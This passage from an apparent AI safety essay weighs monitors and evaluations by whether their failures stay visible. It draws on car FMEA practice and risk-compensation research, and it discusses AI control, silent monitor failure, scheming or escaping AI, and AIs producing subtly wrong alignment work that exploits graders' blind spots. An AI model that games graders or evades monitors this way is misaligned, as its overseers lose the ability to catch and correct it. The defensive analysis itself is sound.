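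The car industry moved in a similar direction. In 2019 the American and German industry associations published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains that the tables give the most weight to severity and the least to detection. A fault that scores 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection has a risk priority number of 120, as does one that scores 2, 6 and 10. The first could injure or kill people, so the tables rate it high even though it is very likely to be detected. The team must then act or record a strong justification for not acting. Customers would barely notice the second, so the tables rate it low and require no action.

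Wheeler's mathematical objection doesn't apply to the value formula, because the formula multiplies probabilities by losses rather than rankings by rankings. One reader of his column proposed fixing FMEA the same way, by multiplying the cost of a failure in dollars by its probability and by the probability of missing it. The reader conceded that exact figures are much harder to get in practice than in theory. They are also hard to get for AI safety measures, so a lead of 1.72 to 1.54 shouldn't be treated as decisive.

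The handbook ranks detection last for cars, which is more of a challenge to giving it so much weight in an AI safety measure. Part of the answer is that detection in an ordinary FMEA means catching a bad part or design before it reaches the customer, whereas in the value formula it means learning that a safeguard is broken while people are still relying on it, which changes how much harm the fault does. The handbook has a separate chapter for vehicles that monitor their own faults. According to Quality Training Portal, a training site, a monitoring rating replaces the detection score in that chapter because a system that notices a fault and responds can reduce its severity or remove the effect entirely.

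Car engineers also don't give full credit to untried tests. AIAG's (2020) corrections to the handbook give a new, unproven test method a detection score of 7, toward the bad end of the scale, even if there is time to change the production tools afterwards. A rushed AI team that has just written an evaluation should probably be similarly modest in estimating *d*.

### Whether people take more risk when they feel protected

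The case for visible failure depends heavily on *R*, so it matters whether people take more risk when they believe something protects them. Researchers call this risk compensation and have argued about it in road safety and public health for decades.

The best-known test of risk compensation involves bicycle helmets. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten suggested that people who wear helmets cycle more safely, although this may only mean that cautious people buy helmets. Only three studies observed the same cyclists without a helmet and then with one, and none supported the hypothesis.

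In one of the three studies, habitual helmet wearers rode more slowly when they took their helmets off. The reviewers didn't count this as evidence of risk compensation, which they define as taking more risk after putting protection on. The distinction matters less for an AI developer, because a company that would be more careful without its monitor is relying on it, whether an experiment adds the monitor or removes it.

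The two supportive studies came from the same laboratory. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told volunteers that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a computer task, where a helmet offered no protection. If the result held up, it would show a surprising kind of reliance, but a computer task is very different from cycling in traffic.

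Mobile-device location data from the pandemic give more support. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) compared behaviour before and after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks. Under the orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and made more visits to some businesses, especially restaurants. The researchers couldn't tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. Going out more may be a reasonable response to a mask that works, just as it is reasonable to rely on a sound evaluation.

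Others think worrying about risk compensation does more harm than good. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) argued against the concern in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*. According to a summary from Behaviour Change by Design (2020), risk compensation isn't discernible at the population level after the introduction of HIV-prevention drugs or HPV vaccination, and belief in it may itself discourage governments from adopting useful measures. A rejoinder on The BMJ's website objected that the evidence on masks concerned hand-washing, which is only one of the ways people might compensate. The evidence on HIV drugs is also disputed. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) acknowledge that a growing number of studies attribute a rise in other infections to risk compensation, though they want the field to stop concentrating on it.

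These studies cast doubt on the assumption that engineers will grow careless simply because a monitor is running. But they are about personal habits, and much of the reliance on safety measures at AI companies comes from formal decisions. If a developer releases a model only after it passes an evaluation, the extra risk depends on the result, whether or not anyone feels safer.

*R* may therefore be larger for an evaluation that decides a release than for a monitor that nobody discusses. If *R* were 20 for the evaluation and 5 for the monitor, the monitor's value would rise from 1.72 to 2.62 and the evaluation's would stay at 1.54. But *R* could also be larger for the monitor. A company might give its AI access to sensitive systems precisely because a monitor is in place, and it would then be relying mostly on the monitor.

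### Objections to favouring visible failure

Some developers would release a model whatever the evaluation found. They don't rely on the result, so a silent failure can't mislead them into taking more risk. Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way in a race. In the simplified game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even when the private risk was at its highest setting, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often. Because this was a game, the result is only weak evidence of how often an AI company would do the same.

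If *R* is 0, the formula gives the evaluation a value of 6.94 and the monitor 2.92, but this assumes that the evaluation still has a benefit of 10 when it works. An evaluation does most of its good by changing a decision, so if the developer is going to ignore the result, *B* is also close to 0 and the evaluation is worth about −0.06. A monitor can still catch a harmful action after a reckless release, so its value stays at 2.92. An ignored evaluation may have some value as evidence. *Ten people on the inside* lists gathering concrete evidence of risk as one way for a small safety team to win support, though a commenter warned that a very irresponsible company might block publication or stop the research.

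A visible failure also annoys staff, who may switch the measure off. In the example, the monitor loses its advantage if the harm from a noticed failure rises from 2 to about 2.4, and removing a monitor that could have been repaired might easily do more harm than that. Removing it may still do less harm than raising its threshold until nobody complains, if managers would go on trusting the weakened monitor.

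A team can reduce the annoyance without hiding the failure. Shlegeris prefers techniques that keep most of their complexity inside one team, and a team could contain noisy alerts in the same way. Even a flood of alerts gives other engineers no reason to complain if it reaches only the safety staff. A company is also less likely to switch off a measure it finds useful. Commenters on his post suggested combining after-the-fact monitoring with analyses the company wants anyway, or choosing measures that improve the product, for example by catching jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions).

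Another objection is that the first visible sign of failure may be the disaster itself. Everyone noticed the CrowdStrike crashes, but by then most of the damage was done. This is why *d* counts only the defects that people notice in time. Suppose people notice nine in ten of the monitor's defects, but notice half of those because of the harm they cause. Then *d* is 0.45, and the monitor's value falls from 1.72 to −3.14, which is worse than having no monitor and knowing it.

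*AI Safety* (2024) extends this worry with the example of a climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she gets higher before she falls and is hurt more badly. Similarly, if a safety measure delays an AI's first failure until the AI is more powerful, it may do more harm than good. This conclusion follows if we are certain that the measure has this effect, but that is a demanding condition. A measure that fails visibly while the AI is still weak also gives developers a reason to pull back. The argument is much stronger against a measure that fails silently and still appears to work as the AI becomes more powerful.

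Finally, people may notice a failure and do nothing. To allow for this, *d* should include only the defects that somebody both notices and acts on. The monitor is then worth less than the evaluation if people act on fewer than 98% of the defects they notice, and its value is negative below about 82%. These figures assume that the company keeps relying fully on a monitor it knows is broken. In practice, knowing about the defect would probably make some people more careful.

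Even so, the chance of noticing a failure is worth much less without a rule that forces somebody to respond, such as an automatic pause. Concerned employees can show a known failure to their managers or the public, and one commenter on Shlegeris's post thought that whistleblowing and anonymous leaks would go well with concrete evidence of risk. But leaks and whistleblowing are a slow and difficult way to get a monitor repaired.

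### Bad work that looks good

Most of the measures discussed so far are meant to catch an AI that misbehaves. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the greater danger is an AI that doesn't misbehave but does bad work that nobody recognises as bad. AI control is the study of safety measures that hold up even if the AI is deliberately trying to defeat them, and Shlegeris is one of its main proponents.

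Wentworth's argument begins with the hope that early, roughly human-level AI will help make superintelligent AI safe. A company asks its AI for a solution and gets what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The staff can't test the solution on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and they don't understand the problem well enough to spot the error. They believe they have solved the problem, build the stronger system, and discover the error too late or never.

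Checks may add to the false assurance. If the company asks the AI to criticise its own proposal, the AI may produce arguments that sound convincing to these particular researchers but contain subtle, lethal loopholes. Somebody may also probe the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its solution could still be wrong. Wentworth thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the risk of catastrophe comes from elsewhere.

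In the formula, *R* is very large and *d* is close to 0. If Wentworth is right, the chance of noticing a failure should count for a great deal, but a noisy monitor is the wrong choice. A sabotage monitor could work perfectly, report no sabotage, and leave the company more confident in research that is wrong.

Shlegeris accepted much of this as a fair account of the limits of AI control. He was not convinced that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort, because stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research seemed robustly good to him. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of the field. About eight months later, Wentworth replied that they had found their central disagreement, which was how likely scheming would be in early AI and how hard it would be to fix, but that the discussion had stopped there without either of them really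 arguing the point.

Another commenter put invented numbers on Wentworth's model. In this example, early AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9%. Spending an extra billion dollars on control halves the first risk and raises the chance of survival to 0.95%. Spending the same money on alignment (making AI systems want what their developers intend) cuts the second risk to 98% and raises the chance of survival to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were well worth paying for, but the gain from alignment is 18 times as large, which supports Wentworth's view of which should come first.

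Some readers doubted that bad work would stay hidden. They suggested that an AI's work on old puzzles in physics or biology, where people can check the answers, would show whether it was competent. One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* predicted in reply that the same AI would produce checkable breakthroughs in those fields and slop in alignment. Where answers are hard to check, human graders make predictable mistakes, and training rewards an AI for exploiting them. A known-positive test drawn from easy problems would therefore overestimate *d* for hard ones.

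Commercial pressure may help here. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, which finds Wentworth's claim plausible, suggests that this pressure brings the interests of safety and capabilities researchers closer together. Customers don't want work that only looks right either. But they will mostly notice errors in things they can check, so the errors Wentworth fears most might be the last that anyone invests in fixing.

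In a similar disagreement, one commenter worried that good control would prevent minor, visible accidents with weak AIs, and so prevent the alarm that might make people careful before stronger AIs arrive. Shlegeris answered that the same complaint applies to alignment research, and that control might catch an AI in the act, which would warn people without an accident. The commenter granted this but pointed out that a company might not withdraw a model even after catching it trying to do something very bad.

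### Making silent failures visible

So far *d* has been fixed for each measure, but a developer can work to raise it. In the example, the evaluation becomes more valuable than the monitor if its *d* rises from 0.1 to about 0.14. At 0.5 the evaluation's value is 3.70, and at 0.9 it is 5.86, more than three times the monitor's. If the monitor's defects were certain to be noticed, its value would rise only to 2.80. A rushed developer may therefore do better to choose the measure that holds up best when put in place in haste, and use a little of the time saved to make its failures visible.

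Known-positive tests are the most direct way to do this, and airport security uses them routinely. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The machine reveals that it was a test if the screener flags the picture, and records a miss otherwise. Supervisors can then measure how often screeners catch threats, even at an airport where nobody has ever tried to smuggle in a bomb, and the screeners get practice at finding them.

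An AI company could plant staged misbehaviour in the sessions its monitor reads. Five examples are enough to expose a monitor that has stopped working, because one that normally catches 90% of misbehaviour would miss all five only once in 100,000 tries. Measuring how well a working monitor performs takes more examples, since even one that catches thirty out of thirty could still miss almost 10% of similar misbehaviour. A company in a hurry can still run the smaller test, because a few examples take only an afternoon to write. Somebody other than the monitor's designer should ideally write them, since the designer may overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour in both the monitor and the test.

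A running signal takes even less work. The monitor regularly reports how many sessions it has read, and a separate program compares this with the number that took place. If 10,000 sessions took place and the monitor read 9,200, somebody gets an alert about the missing 800. This would expose a lost data feed within minutes instead of months. It can't detect a monitor that reads every session but misjudges them, so it should never replace a known-positive test.

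The developer could also make the AI's access to its tools depend on the signal, so that the AI stops when the monitor does. This prevents the harm from running unmonitored, but it raises *C* and, like OpenAI's pause rule, gives people a reason to ask for exceptions. The signal alone takes about a day to set up and needs no cooperation from other teams, so it is more likely to last.

Keeping complete records lets a team search later, with better tools, for failures it missed. OpenAI could discover that graders had seen its models' reasoning only because it still had earlier training runs to scan. Saving everything suits a hurried team because staff don't have to decide what to keep or know in advance what to look for. The records must be stored where the AI can't alter them. Later analysis can't undo a theft or an escape, but it can still help with slower harms, such as a flaw hidden in the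 company's code. However, somebody has to go back and look, and a hurried team will keep putting that off unless the search runs automatically.

Outside evaluators are the best protection against a blind spot shared by a measure and its test, but they are the hardest to arrange in a hurry. Barrett and colleagues needed roughly four person-months to review one safety case, and an outsider needs access, contracts and someone inside to answer questions. Even insiders may struggle to get the information they need. Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* expected companies to keep information in separate teams, sometimes on purpose, and one thought poor communication was the default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people.

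Much of the outsiders' work can happen before the rush. Shlegeris expects far more people worried about AI risk to be outside such a company than inside it, and he recommends research that its small safety team can import. Outsiders could carefully prepare staged misbehaviour, models with known faults and running signals in advance, so that a team with one week would only have to run them.
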